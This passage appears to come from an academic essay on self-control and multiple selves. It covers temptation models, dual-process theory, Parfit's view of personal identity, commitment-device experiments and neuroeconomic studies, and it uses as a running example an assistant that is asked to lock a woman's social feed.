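In this example, u is 5 for a salad and 2 for a burger, and v is 0 for the salad and 2 for the burger. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest sum of u and v. The model then subtracts the pull of the most tempting dish from that sum, whether or not she eats that dish.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
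| Salad only | Salad | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | (5 + 0) − 2 = 3 |
| Burger only | Burger | (2 + 2) − 2 = 2 |

She eats salad from both of the first two menus, but when the burger is also available, resisting it takes away 2 units. In the morning, she would therefore sacrifice up to 2 units to go to a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers. If the burger's temptation were 4, the burger's sum would be 6 and the salad's 5, so she would give in. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 2, the same as the burger alone.

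This person has one consistent ranking of menus and pays to remove an option. The formula is equivalent to choosing the dish with the highest u after subtracting the temptation resisted, which gives 5 − 2 = 3 for the salad and 2 − 0 = 2 for the burger. The same numbers can therefore also be read as describing two selves, with u belonging to a planner and v to a doer whom the planner must restrain. Bénabou and Pycia showed in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* that Gul and Pesendorfer's whole theory can take this form.

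The translation also works in the other direction. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, showed that with finitely many options and periods, one person with overwhelming temptations behaves exactly like a series of beta-delta selves. An observer who sees only which menus people choose and what they then eat may therefore be unable to tell how many selves they have. Choices can still rule out particular theories. For example, the switch from broccoli to yogurt contradicts Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, in which adding ice cream lowers the value of eating either dish by the same amount. But it contradicts the simplest version of Fudenberg and Levine's game for the same reason, so it is evidence against a particular cost of self-control, whether the person has one self or two. Fudenberg and Levine say that their model could equally describe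 a single self with two interacting subsystems.

The number of selves makes more difference to judgements about welfare than to predictions. If the woman at lunch is a separate self who wants the burger, closing the burger bar harms that self and is a clear improvement only if every self gains. If she is one person with a temptation, closing the bar makes her better off. Fudenberg and Levine reach a similar conclusion with two selves, because the long-run self already counts all the short-run selves' pleasures. The assistant faces the same uncertainty about the feed. On the one-self view, it should also notice that a lock it will open on request leaves the feed on the menu, because the woman would still have to resist asking.

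### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, automatic and largely unconscious thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate and conscious thinking (System 2). Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, describe two views of how the systems interact. In the first, the systems reach judgements independently and one judgement prevails. In the second, System 1 suggests an answer and System 2 either lets it stand or overrides it.

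In his recent work, Shefrin identifies the doer with System 1 and the planner with System 2. He argues that the evidence favours two-system models over games between successive selves, because those games assume that people make difficult calculations quickly and without effort. Shefrin is hardly neutral, since he helped invent the planner-doer model, but few people use backward induction for everyday choices such as picking a snack.

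The main objection to dual-process theory is that the features it assigns to each system do not reliably occur together. Driving and reading music, for example, take close attention at first and become automatic with practice. A practised driver brakes quickly and with little effort, but she does it on purpose and could stop herself. The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh pressed this objection in 2018. If speed, effort, awareness and intention can vary separately, there are many kinds of mental process and no good reason to sort them into two.

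Defenders reply that the theory never required all these features to occur together. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had argued in 2013 that most of them are typical of one kind of thinking but do not define it. They defined slow thinking by its need for working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they reason. This answers the objection fairly well, but it gives less support to the planner-doer model. A process that works without working memory need not lead to greedy or short-sighted choices, and people can use a lot of working memory to plan a binge.

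Masatlioglu and Vu's own model shows how far the two distinctions can diverge. In their model, System 2 controls a choice with probability α and always picks the option it ranks highest. Otherwise System 1 picks at random, favouring options with greater weight w. The probability of choosing x from a set S is

The probability of choosing x from the set S is (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of the weights in S), plus α if x is System 2's favourite.

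Suppose α is 0.2, System 2's favourite has a weight of 0.1, and three other options have weights of 0.3 each. When the favourite is paired with one other option, the person chooses it 40% of the time. From a set of three, she chooses it 31% of the time, less often than either alternative. From all four, she chooses it 28% of the time and each of the others 24%. Someone who saw only her choices from the smaller sets would conclude that she liked it least.

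Masatlioglu and Vu also fitted the model to 88 people's choices between payments ranging from 7 guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. It fitted better than several standard models, with System 2 in control an estimated 62.5% of the time. But they assumed that System 2 always prefers the earlier payment, because that was the most common pattern in the data. Under the fitted weights, System 1 favours the largest and latest payment. The deliberate system is therefore the impatient one here, the reverse of the planner-doer model.

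A good fit also does not show that there are two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes someone who remembers which option is best with probability α and otherwise guesses, or someone who follows a recommended ranking some of the time.

### Does the impulsive part have preferences?

The planner-doer model gives the doer preferences. The doer ranks amounts of pleasure and responds to incentives, since enough guilt makes it stop eating. It is less clear that Masatlioglu and Vu's System 1 has preferences. Its weights can represent how much it likes an option, but they can also represent how familiar or noticeable the option is. In one application, the weight depends only on a product's position in an online list. A shop could then change the weight by moving the product down the page, and it would be odd to say that this changed anyone's preferences.

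In other models, the impulsive part does not rank outcomes. Embrey describes one in which an addict in a "hot" state takes the drug whatever the consequences. He distinguishes people who give the future little weight from people who act without considering it. The first group in a sense choose their outcomes, while the second group's outcomes are unintended.

Habits can serve either the planner or the doer, so a person's automatic behaviour may include both the temptation and her defence against it. In Shefrin's version of the model, System 1 produces the doer's impulses, but it also enforces rules such as "don't dip into capital", which people follow without thinking. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that a long-run self might deliberately train such habits.

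One way to tell a habit from a preference is to check whether the behaviour depends on its results. If the woman picks up her phone at 11.30, finds nothing new and keeps flicking through the same posts, habit is a likely explanation. If she looks for a particular friend's messages and stops when she has read them, she was acting on a preference. An assistant has much less reason to defer to the habit than to the wish to hear from her friend. Her order to unlock the feed is more than a habit, because she has to remember the lock, work out who can remove it and phrase her request, which takes thinking that psychologists assign to System 2.

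## Parfit's argument and the claims of future selves

The planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model gives a pleasure in thirty years the same weight as a pleasure today. This seems reasonable because the same person will enjoy both. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that being the same person matters less than people think.

### What survival consists of

Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that records the state of all his cells, destroys his body and transmits the record to Mars. A second machine there uses new matter to build an exact copy of him, including the cut on his lip from shaving that morning. Some people think this would be a fast way to travel, while others think he would die. In another version, the machine leaves him alive but damages his heart, and he can talk to his copy by video during the few days he has left. He and his copy now seem to be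 two people, since pinching one doesn't hurt the other.

Parfit describes a long series of possible operations on himself. In the first, surgeons do nothing. In each later one, they replace a few more of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at thirty, so the patient wakes up with fewer of his memories and more of hers. In the last, they destroy his body and build a copy of Garbo. He survives the first operation and doesn't survive the last. If the patient must always be either Parfit or someone else, as most people assume, then somewhere in the series a few cells make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever find out where. Parfit thought it more plausible that in the middle cases, the question of whether he survives has no answer. Someone who knew which cells and memories remained would know everything that had happened.

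This view, called reductionism, holds that a person's continued existence consists only of physical and psychological connections, with no soul or other separate thing behind them. Parfit knew of no evidence for souls, but he allowed that there could have been some. For example, a Japanese woman might have remembered burying a bracelet as a Celtic warrior, and archaeologists might have dug it up where she said it was.

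Even if identity has blurred edges, it could still be what people should care about, so Parfit needed a further case. In it, surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. People have survived with one working hemisphere, and Parfit took split-brain patients as evidence that a stream of consciousness can divide. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived. When both work, he cannot be both of the resulting people, because they are two, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. The best description is that he is neither. But he is related to each of them as he would have been to a sole survivor. He asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" and concludes that identity is not what matters in survival.

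On Parfit's view, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or a trait. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may have few direct links to herself at twenty, but strong connections from each day to the next still join them. Connectedness has degrees, whereas continuity either holds or doesn't. Parfit (1973) had already written that personal identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that "in its nature it has degrees".

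### What follows for prudence

According to the traditional theory of self-interest, a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. Parfit replies that she may care less about the parts to which she is less psychologically connected. Suppose an action brings her a gain of 10 now and a loss of 15 in thirty years, and her connectedness to herself at that time is 0.5. If her concern is proportional to connectedness, the loss counts as 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, and the gain outweighs it. On Parfit's view, she can take the action without being irrational, even though it makes her life as a whole worse by 5.

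Parfit thought that continuity matters too, and this can change the result. If half of her concern depends on continuity, which is complete, the future has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The loss then counts as 11.25, so she should refuse. Parfit gives no formula for dividing concern between the two relations, and he admits that his theory needs an account of when a discount is too steep.

This discount is very different from present bias. A person is not much more closely connected to herself tomorrow than to herself next month, so Parfit's argument hardly applies to the near future. The woman who asks for the lock at nine has almost all the same memories, aims and traits at 11.30. Parfit's theory therefore gives the assistant no reason to treat her as two people that evening.

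A person whose concern for her future depends on both connectedness and continuity can also be exploited. Suppose that half of her concern depends on connectedness, which halves every decade, and half on continuity, which stays constant. She then gives benefits a weight of 1 now, 0.75 in ten years and 0.625 in twenty. At thirty, she compares a benefit of 8 at forty with a benefit of 10 at fifty. They are worth 6 and 6.25 to her, so she would pay a small fee to swap the first for the second. At forty, they are worth 8 and 7.5, so she would pay another fee to swap back, leaving her with the original benefit and two fees poorer. If only connectedness counted and it faded at a constant rate, her discounting would be exponential and her ranking would not reverse.

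A defender of equal concern for all parts of her future may object that they are all equally hers. Parfit (1982) answers in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that all his relatives are, in one sense, equally his relatives, including the birds outside his window, with whom he shares an ancestor. But it doesn't follow that he should leave the birds as much money as his children.

In that paper he also relied on a general principle, that a weaker form of an important relation may reasonably count for less. He withdrew this step in the book because an opponent could say that connectedness is an exception to the principle. The book argues more directly that since connectedness is one of our reasons for concern about the future, it can't be irrational to care less when there is less of it. But connectedness might matter only up to a threshold. A candidate who wins an election by a landslide is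 no more the mayor than one who wins narrowly, and a future pain might similarly be fully mine once there is enough connection.

### Imprudence as a wrong to someone else

Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him fifty years later. Parfit argues that if the boy's choice is not irrational, we should still call it morally wrong. Like a member of a future generation, the boy's future self cannot vote or defend himself.

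Parfit argues that it is wrong to treat one's future self in any way that it would be wrong to treat another person. His reasons are that treating one's future self badly increases the total amount of suffering, whoever bears it, and that people may have special duties to their future selves, as they do to their children or pupils. *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò, 2023) also treats prudence as a moral matter, with requirements towards both present and future selves.

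This strengthens the case for intervening. Many people think they have a right to act irrationally if they harm only themselves, but few claim a right to do serious wrong. Parfit also gives reasons not to intervene, since people learn from their own mistakes and outsiders often can't tell what is a mistake. His discount applies only to the person making the choice. A doctor or an assistant shares no memories or intentions with the boy or the man of sixty-five, and so doesn't have Parfit's reason to care less about the man.

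Parfit's strongest example of one self binding another is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise not to revoke it even if he changes his mind, because the man who asks will be only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may plausibly feel that he cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

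Parfit distinguishes the Russian's case from a promise to withhold cigarettes from someone who later begs for them. Addiction clouds the smoker's later judgement, so the same person's earlier, clear judgement can prevail. The Russian is clear-headed at both ages, which also makes his case harder than many cases of advance directives in dementia.

*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complicated than Parfit supposes and that the world he describes might be much harder to live in. One complication is that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away an estate that somebody else was going to inherit. A sharper distinction between the two selves may strengthen the wife's loyalty to the young man, but it also weakens his right to dispose of the older man's property.

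The same difficulty arises when people impose a burden on someone for his later good. Parfit compares two hardships imposed on a child, one that benefits him when he grows up and one that brings a similar benefit to his younger brother. Most people think only the second could be unfair. Reductionists may be less sure, because the child is only loosely connected to the adult he becomes. They might demand a much larger benefit to the adult before accepting the child's burden. Or they might decide that the boundaries between people matter less too, and try to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, as utilitarians do. Parfit thought his view gave some support to both responses.

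A more extreme conclusion is that a later benefit never compensates for an earlier burden. A benefit could then compensate only for a burden felt at the same time, as when a mountain view makes up for the freezing wind on a climber's face. Parfit thought this view was defensible but that we need not accept it. It would explain why Schelling could not weigh Ahab's agony against the life it saved, but it would also mean that a dental patient's later relief never compensates her for the pain of the drilling.

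### One body, one animal, one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard granted for the sake of argument that no deep fact unites a person over time, but argued that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. You have one body, so you have to settle your conflicts somehow. If the two halves of your brain sent your limbs contradictory signals, neither half would achieve anything. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as choosing between your desires, which requires some principle of choice that you regard as your own.

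Korsgaard extends this argument over time by pointing out that careers, friendships and even healthy habits take years. She argues that if you choose them, you must identify with your future "in order to be what you are even now". She also compares a person to a state. People who share a territory need a way to make joint decisions, and they can create one without any hidden entity that makes them a nation.

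Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail. Korsgaard explains well why a person can't let each momentary self go its own way, but her argument doesn't show that people must care equally about their future selves. A state with one government can still neglect its pensioners, and the boy who smokes could have a coherent plan of life that ends at fifty. The need for a single decision also doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow the woman's decision at nine or the one at 11.30.

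Animalists reject Parfit's account of what people are. They hold that each of us is a human organism, which lasts from before birth until death whatever happens to its memories. The philosopher Eric Olson argues that the animal in your chair has a working brain and presumably thinks, so if you are not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. If animalism is right, the man of sixty-five with lung cancer is the boy who started smoking, however little they have in common. But an animalist could still agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters, so animalism alone doesn't show that we should care equally about all parts of our future.

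A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong reports that Meghan Sullivan, in *Time Biases*, prefers to model a person as a single agent and concludes that people should care as much about their distant future selves as about their present ones. The reviewer objects that the alternative she discusses first has a person change abruptly between stages, whereas real people change gradually. A simpler defence of equal concern is that a pain in forty years will hurt as much as the same pain today. The same is true of a stranger's pain, so this argument supports general benevolence rather than special concern for oneself.

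### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how people should decide when their values change, sometimes because of the decision itself. He recalls in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after wondering for a long time whether to adopt a child. Someone's present values may favour staying child-free, while the values she would have as a parent favour parenthood. Pettigrew proposes that she treat herself as a group of selves and base her choice on a weighted average of their utilities.

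Suppose that she assigns these weights and utilities:

| Self | Weight | Utility of having a child | Utility of staying child-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Present | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Future | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Weighted average | | 5.3 | 5.6 |

She should stay child-free, but if she changes the weights to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the averages become 6.4 and 5.8, and she should have the child. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but the outcome depends on the weights. Connectedness could help to set them, and past selves might deserve some weight for sacrifices they made for later ones, but neither consideration gives a number.

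Averaging the selves' utilities also requires a common scale. Doubling both of the future self's utilities changes none of her rankings, but with the original weights it raises the averages to 8.0 and 7.4 and reverses the decision. Economists face the same problem when they add up the utilities of different people. The problem may be easier to solve within one life, because the selves share many memories and can compare some experiences directly.

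The philosopher L. A. Paul raises another objection, arguing that people can't know what parenthood will be worth to them before experiencing it. One answer is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If the future parent's utility is equally likely to be 9 or 5, it enters the calculation as 7, and the average for having a child falls to 4.7. Paul replies that people who rely on such estimates may no longer be choosing authentically, from their own point of view.

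Another problem is that the two numbers in the future column belong to two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. An option can therefore score well by producing a self who is easy to please. A drug that made someone ecstatic about counting blades of grass would score very well. She could give that self a low weight, but she would need a reason that does not simply express her present distaste for grass-counting.

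### Do people care less about distant selves?

Psychologists have tested whether people's patience in fact depends on connectedness. In two studies, participants rated how closely two parts of their lives were connected. The closer they rated the connection, the less they discounted money and good days at work over the interval between those parts. In three more studies, participants made choices for characters who were about to go through life-changing events. They preferred benefits to arrive before the change and burdens after it, as if the character would then be somebody else.

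Ratings alone can't establish whether feeling connected to a future self makes people patient, since patient people may simply think more about their futures. In a 2011 paper, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky therefore tried to change how connected people felt. Students about to graduate read that graduation would change who they were either greatly or only a little. The students then chose between a gift certificate worth $120 within a week and one worth up to $240 in a year. Those who had read about great change were less willing to wait. In 2015, the same researchers found that connectedness reduced spending only when people also considered what else the money could buy.

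In 2009, Hal Hershfield and colleagues measured "future self-continuity" by asking people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, with one circle for the present self and one for the future self. People who chose more overlap discounted future rewards less and had more savings. In a 2011 experiment, participants entered a virtual room and saw themselves in a mirror, either at their current age or digitally aged. Asked how they would divide a hypothetical $1,000, those who saw the older face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the others. In a later field experiment, seeing an aged photograph of themselves encouraged Mexican bank customers to contribute to their pensions. The field experiment is better evidence about saving because the contributions were real, but an aged face may work by reminding people that they will need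 a pension, without making them feel closer to their future selves.

Parfit reported that giving up his belief in a deep self was a relief. He had felt as if he were moving through a glass tunnel towards darkness, and then the walls disappeared. Shaun Nichols and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a 2018 study of Tibetan Buddhist monks, whose tradition teaches that there is no lasting self. They compared the monks with lay Tibetan and Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied the continuity of the self most strongly, but they also feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up years of their own lives to extend someone else's. The researchers had expected the monks' denial of a continuous self to make them less afraid of death and more generous.

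Bartels, Nichols and a colleague had earlier found something closer to Parfit's prediction. In four studies, people who expected to change more gave more to others, including real donations to charity. The two results may differ because the monks reported a doctrine, while the other participants reported how much they expected their own values and goals to change. Many other differences between the cultures could also explain the results, such as how often monks think about death. Parfit would not have been greatly surprised by the monks' fear, because he thought evolution had given people a special concern for their own futures that philosophical argument could only briefly suppress.

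## Choice experiments and trials of self-binding

Parfit's selves are decades apart, but most conflicts over cigarettes, savings or a locked feed happen over hours or weeks. Experimenters can observe these shorter conflicts directly by asking someone to choose in advance and again when the moment comes.

### Testing for preference reversals

As a shortcut, many experimenters ask all their questions on one day. Keren and Roelofsma, for example, found that 82% of people preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one four weeks later, but only 37% did when both sums were 26 weeks further off. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, point out that someone can give both answers without changing her mind. Suppose a boy wants to buy his girlfriend a present for her birthday in three weeks. He would rather have $100 now than $110 in four weeks. If both payments come long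 after the birthday, he prefers the $110, and he will still want to wait for it when the $100 comes due.

A clean test therefore gives the same person the same choice twice. The first answer must have real consequences, because people may otherwise just say what sounds sensible. They must also be equally confident of receiving either payment. Andreoni and Sprenger found that people preferred a sooner payment that was certain to a later one with an 80% chance of arriving, but became more patient when the chances were 50% and 40%, the same ratio. People must also not learn anything relevant between the two choices. In an often-cited study, many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth changed their minds in labour, but almost all of them were first-time mothers, who may have learned how much it hurts.

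Few experiments come close to meeting these conditions. In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel asked 23 patients in an addiction programme to choose between a sum of money on Friday and 25% more on Monday, and let them choose again on Friday. Read and van Leeuwen asked people to pick fruit or junk food a week ahead, then let them change their minds just before eating. Sayman and Öncüler offered MBA students smaller and larger sums in successive classes. Read and colleagues offered £20, or £21 a week later, in one experiment and $20, or $21 two weeks later, in another. In the second experiment, the researchers took turns sleeping so that anyone who chose the immediate $20 gift certificate got it within an hour.

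| Experiment | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment, money | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment, money | 19 | 20 |

Present bias predicts more switches in the first column, but only the addiction patients and the snackers showed this pattern. The patients knew each other, wanted money for the weekend and may have realised that their first choice was not binding. The snack result is harder to dismiss, though time may not be the cause. Read and colleagues suggest that someone who has chosen fruit might switch to bacon when they smell it, even if the bacon would take longer to arrive. Some people who switched to the sooner $20 also had new reasons. One woman, for example,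 had since remembered her husband's birthday.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided many of these problems by asking people to schedule tedious work. Their 80 participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and played parts of Tetris games. In the first week, participants divided the work between the second and third weeks. In the second week they divided it again, and a random draw determined which of their decisions they had to carry out. Everyone who finished got $100 at the end of the study regardless of how they had divided the work, so doubts about payment could not favour either date. Participants also did a fixed minimum of work every week before deciding, so they knew how dull it was.

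On average, participants planned 26.6 tasks for the second week but cut this to 24.1 when the day came, which corresponds to a β of 0.89. When the same people divided cash between dates, β was between 0.97 and 0.99. Individuals varied, with 56% of participants present-biased about work and 29% biased toward the future. Participants' bias over work was almost uncorrelated with their bias over money (−0.05). This is some evidence against the idea that each person has one impatient doer who influences every decision. But money may be a poor test of that idea, because people can borrow or draw on savings and needn't spend a payment on the day they receive it.

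Meta-analyses have produced similar results. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, with effort in between. With a β of 0.75 and no other discounting, a person reverses her choice only if the smaller reward is worth more than three-quarters of the larger one. She would not give up 100 units in two days for 50 now, whereas someone with a β of 0.4 would. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, also found present bias on average, but their estimates varied widely between studies. The gap between money and other rewards shrank once they corrected for selective reporting.

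These averages may understate how present-biased people are about everyday temptations. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence of a choice was certain. In the experiment with Greek letters and Tetris, each second-week decision had only a 9% chance of counting, whereas someone deciding whether to open a packet of cigarettes knows that she will get what she chooses.

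### Binding and bundling in the laboratory

Some pigeons restrict their own choices. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, a pigeon got a little food immediately if it pecked a key, and more food later if it left the key alone. Most of the birds pecked on over 95% of trials. Ainslie then gave them an earlier chance to peck a key of a different colour, and pecking it stopped the tempting option from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons learned to peck this key consistently, and they left it alone when it didn't have this effect.

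The pigeons presumably had no plan for their lives and no idea of another self to outwit. To bind themselves, they only needed to prefer the larger reward while both rewards were still some time away, and to learn what the early key did. People may understand much more about what they are doing when they bind themselves, but self-binding alone does not show that they do.

Augenblick and colleagues offered people a similar opportunity in the fourth week of their experiment. Participants could decide whether their advance schedule or their later one would have a 90% chance of counting. When this was free, 59% favoured the advance schedule. Earlier, these people had cut an average of 3.6 tasks from their plans when the day came, compared with 0.9 for the others. They seem to have noticed a conflict and expected it to recur. But when binding themselves cost 25 cents, 91% of participants preferred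 to stay flexible.

Ainslie's bundling theory predicts that people can also become more patient without restricting themselves, if they see today's choice as one of a series. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (Scholten, Scheres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kirby and Guastello tested this. One group chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones on several occasions. A second group faced the same choices, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would probably predict the later ones. A third group had to make a single choice at the start for the whole series. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was the most patient.

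The second group is the better test of Ainslie's theory, because a personal rule leaves later choices open. However, people may have inferred from the suggestion which answer the experimenters wanted. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, argue that the experiment's methodological flaws were too serious for it to establish bundling in people.

One problem is that a series of rewards adds up to more money, and people wait more readily for larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the totals constant. They asked 252 people to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, then divided the same amounts into three or nine instalments. People were willing to wait longer with instalments, especially with nine. Ainslie and colleagues also found strong support for bundling in an experiment with real money that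 separated its effect from those of larger sums and of binding oneself in advance.

But bundling does not always help. Białaszek and Ostaszewski found that people were more patient about a single large reward than about a series of them. Other psychologists have argued that people may indulge themselves more when they know the same choice will come up again, perhaps because they expect to behave better next time and so, in Ainslie's terms, plan to make just one exception.

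### Commitment devices outside the laboratory

In 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a Philippine bank that offered 710 customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so a customer who wanted only to save had no reason to prefer it to an ordinary one, yet 28% of the customers opened it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

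Fewer people accepted a harsher contract. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) let smokers in the Philippines deposit their own money for six months and forfeit it if they failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% signed up. Smokers offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and a similar difference remained in surprise tests after a year. If the whole difference came from the people who signed, the contract raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

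Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan (2004) was much more popular. Employees agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions. At the first company to try the plan, 78% of those offered it joined, and their saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. But employees could leave whenever they liked, and the company did not assign them to the plan at random. Many may have stayed because leaving took effort. The results are good evidence that people will agree to save out of future income, but weaker evidence that they want to bind themselves.

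People who bind themselves can end up worse off. In *When Commitment Fails*, John studied low-income customers who chose their own savings plan and a penalty for abandoning it. Offering the account greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of those who opened one defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

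Suppose that a payment into the account reduces a customer's pleasure by 10 units now and increases it by 15 later. If her β is 0.5, the later benefit counts as 7.5, so she will pay only if the penalty for skipping is more than 2.5. She foresees the conflict but underestimates how strong it will be. She thinks her β is 0.6, which would make the benefit count as 9, so she picks a penalty of 1.5. When the payment falls due, she would lose 7.5 + 1.5 = 9 by skipping it and 10 by making it. She skips it and is 1.5 units worse off than if she had never signed.

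Some people who sign commitment contracts may not have foreseen any conflict. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too little. Many accepted, and they exercised more. The experimenters also offered contracts for going less often, and about half of the people who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. It is hard to see why a planner would want both. Carrera and colleagues found little link between accepting a contract and being inconsistent over time, and people who received information that made them more aware of their inconsistency wanted contracts less.

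A more charitable reading of the last result is that people who learn how often they break their plans may rightly expect to pay the penalty. But this doesn't explain why they would commit themselves in both directions. Confusion, or a wish to go along with whatever the experimenter offers, explains that better. An assistant could check for this before accepting the woman's request to lock her feed, by asking her on another evening whether she would like a rule against locking it. If she agrees to both, her request is weak evidence of what she wants.

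Carrera and colleagues estimated that their contracts made customers worse off on average and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently. Their estimate relies on a beta-delta model that treats present bias as an error, so someone who thinks the present self's preferences should count would calculate the losses differently.

Together, the trials make it likely that some people foresee a conflict and will give something up to influence it. They do not show that the conflict is between two agents, because the single person with temptations in Gul and Pesendorfer's model would also want to be bound.

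The wish to be bound also doesn't show that the earlier preference is better. A participant who postponed some Greek transcription still did her work, and when she postponed it she knew how tired she was. It is easier to side with the smokers' earlier preference, but mainly because smoking damages their lungs. Signing lets the bank keep a smoker's deposit, so whether it is good for her depends on whether the contract helps her quit and how much she loses if it doesn't.

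### One valuation system or two

Researchers have also used brain scans to look for a planner and a doer. In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned people as they chose between gift certificates that differed in value and delay. Some regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to choices at every delay and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that the brain has an impatient system and a patient one, corresponding to β and δ.

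However, people also value immediate rewards more, so a region that simply tracked value would respond more strongly to them. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this possibility in 2007 by offering people a choice between $20 immediately and a delayed reward that varied in size and delay. Activity in the supposedly impatient regions rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed reward, as inferred from their choices. Activity did not fall more steeply with delay than the person's own valuation did, as it should have if these regions belonged to an impatient system.

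Later studies have mostly supported a shared valuation that other processes can influence. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters' brains as they chose food. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the dieters wanted each item. In dieters with good self-control, this activity reflected health as well as taste. Activity in a more lateral region was higher when these dieters turned down tasty but unhealthy food.

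Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) tested whether the left lateral prefrontal cortex affects choices between immediate and delayed rewards by disrupting it with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but they rated the attractiveness of the rewards much as before. So this region probably helps people act on their valuations rather than holding a rival set of them.

A single value signal does not prove that a person has only one set of preferences, because the signal may combine several conflicting wants, just as a couple's joint bank balance reflects what both of them spend. Two systems with different discount rates would not necessarily be two preference-holders either. A scan can show that one region responds more steeply to delay than another, but it cannot show whether either region has goals or whether anything matters to it.

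## Studies of experience and memory: which one should count

Choice experiments record what people pick, but not how the choice turned out for them. The woman with the feed may judge her hour of scrolling differently at the time than at breakfast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called these two points of view the experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and the remembering self, which looks back and judges.

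### Measuring experience and memory

Experienced utility is the sum over time of how good or bad each moment feels as a person lives it. In the laboratory, people can turn a dial to show how they feel from second to second. In daily life, researchers use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to report how they feel. Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger helped develop a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Longer episodes count for more. The method still relies on memory, but only of the day before.

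Remembered utility is how good or bad someone judges an episode to have been. Researchers ask people to give the episode one overall rating or to rank it against others, such as two days in bed with flu. They may also ask which of two episodes people would rather repeat. Neither kind of utility has to match how strongly the person wanted the episode beforehand.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the case for adding up moments with a course of painful daily injections. Someone who has nine injections instead of seven should suffer two injections' worth of extra pain. This is persuasive if every injection hurts equally. But adding up ratings from a dial assumes that a moment rated 8 is twice as bad as one rated 4, which is harder to know.

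When people look back on an episode, they seem to judge it by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, rather than by adding up all its moments. This is called the peak-end rule. The length of the episode makes little difference to their judgement, which is called duration neglect.

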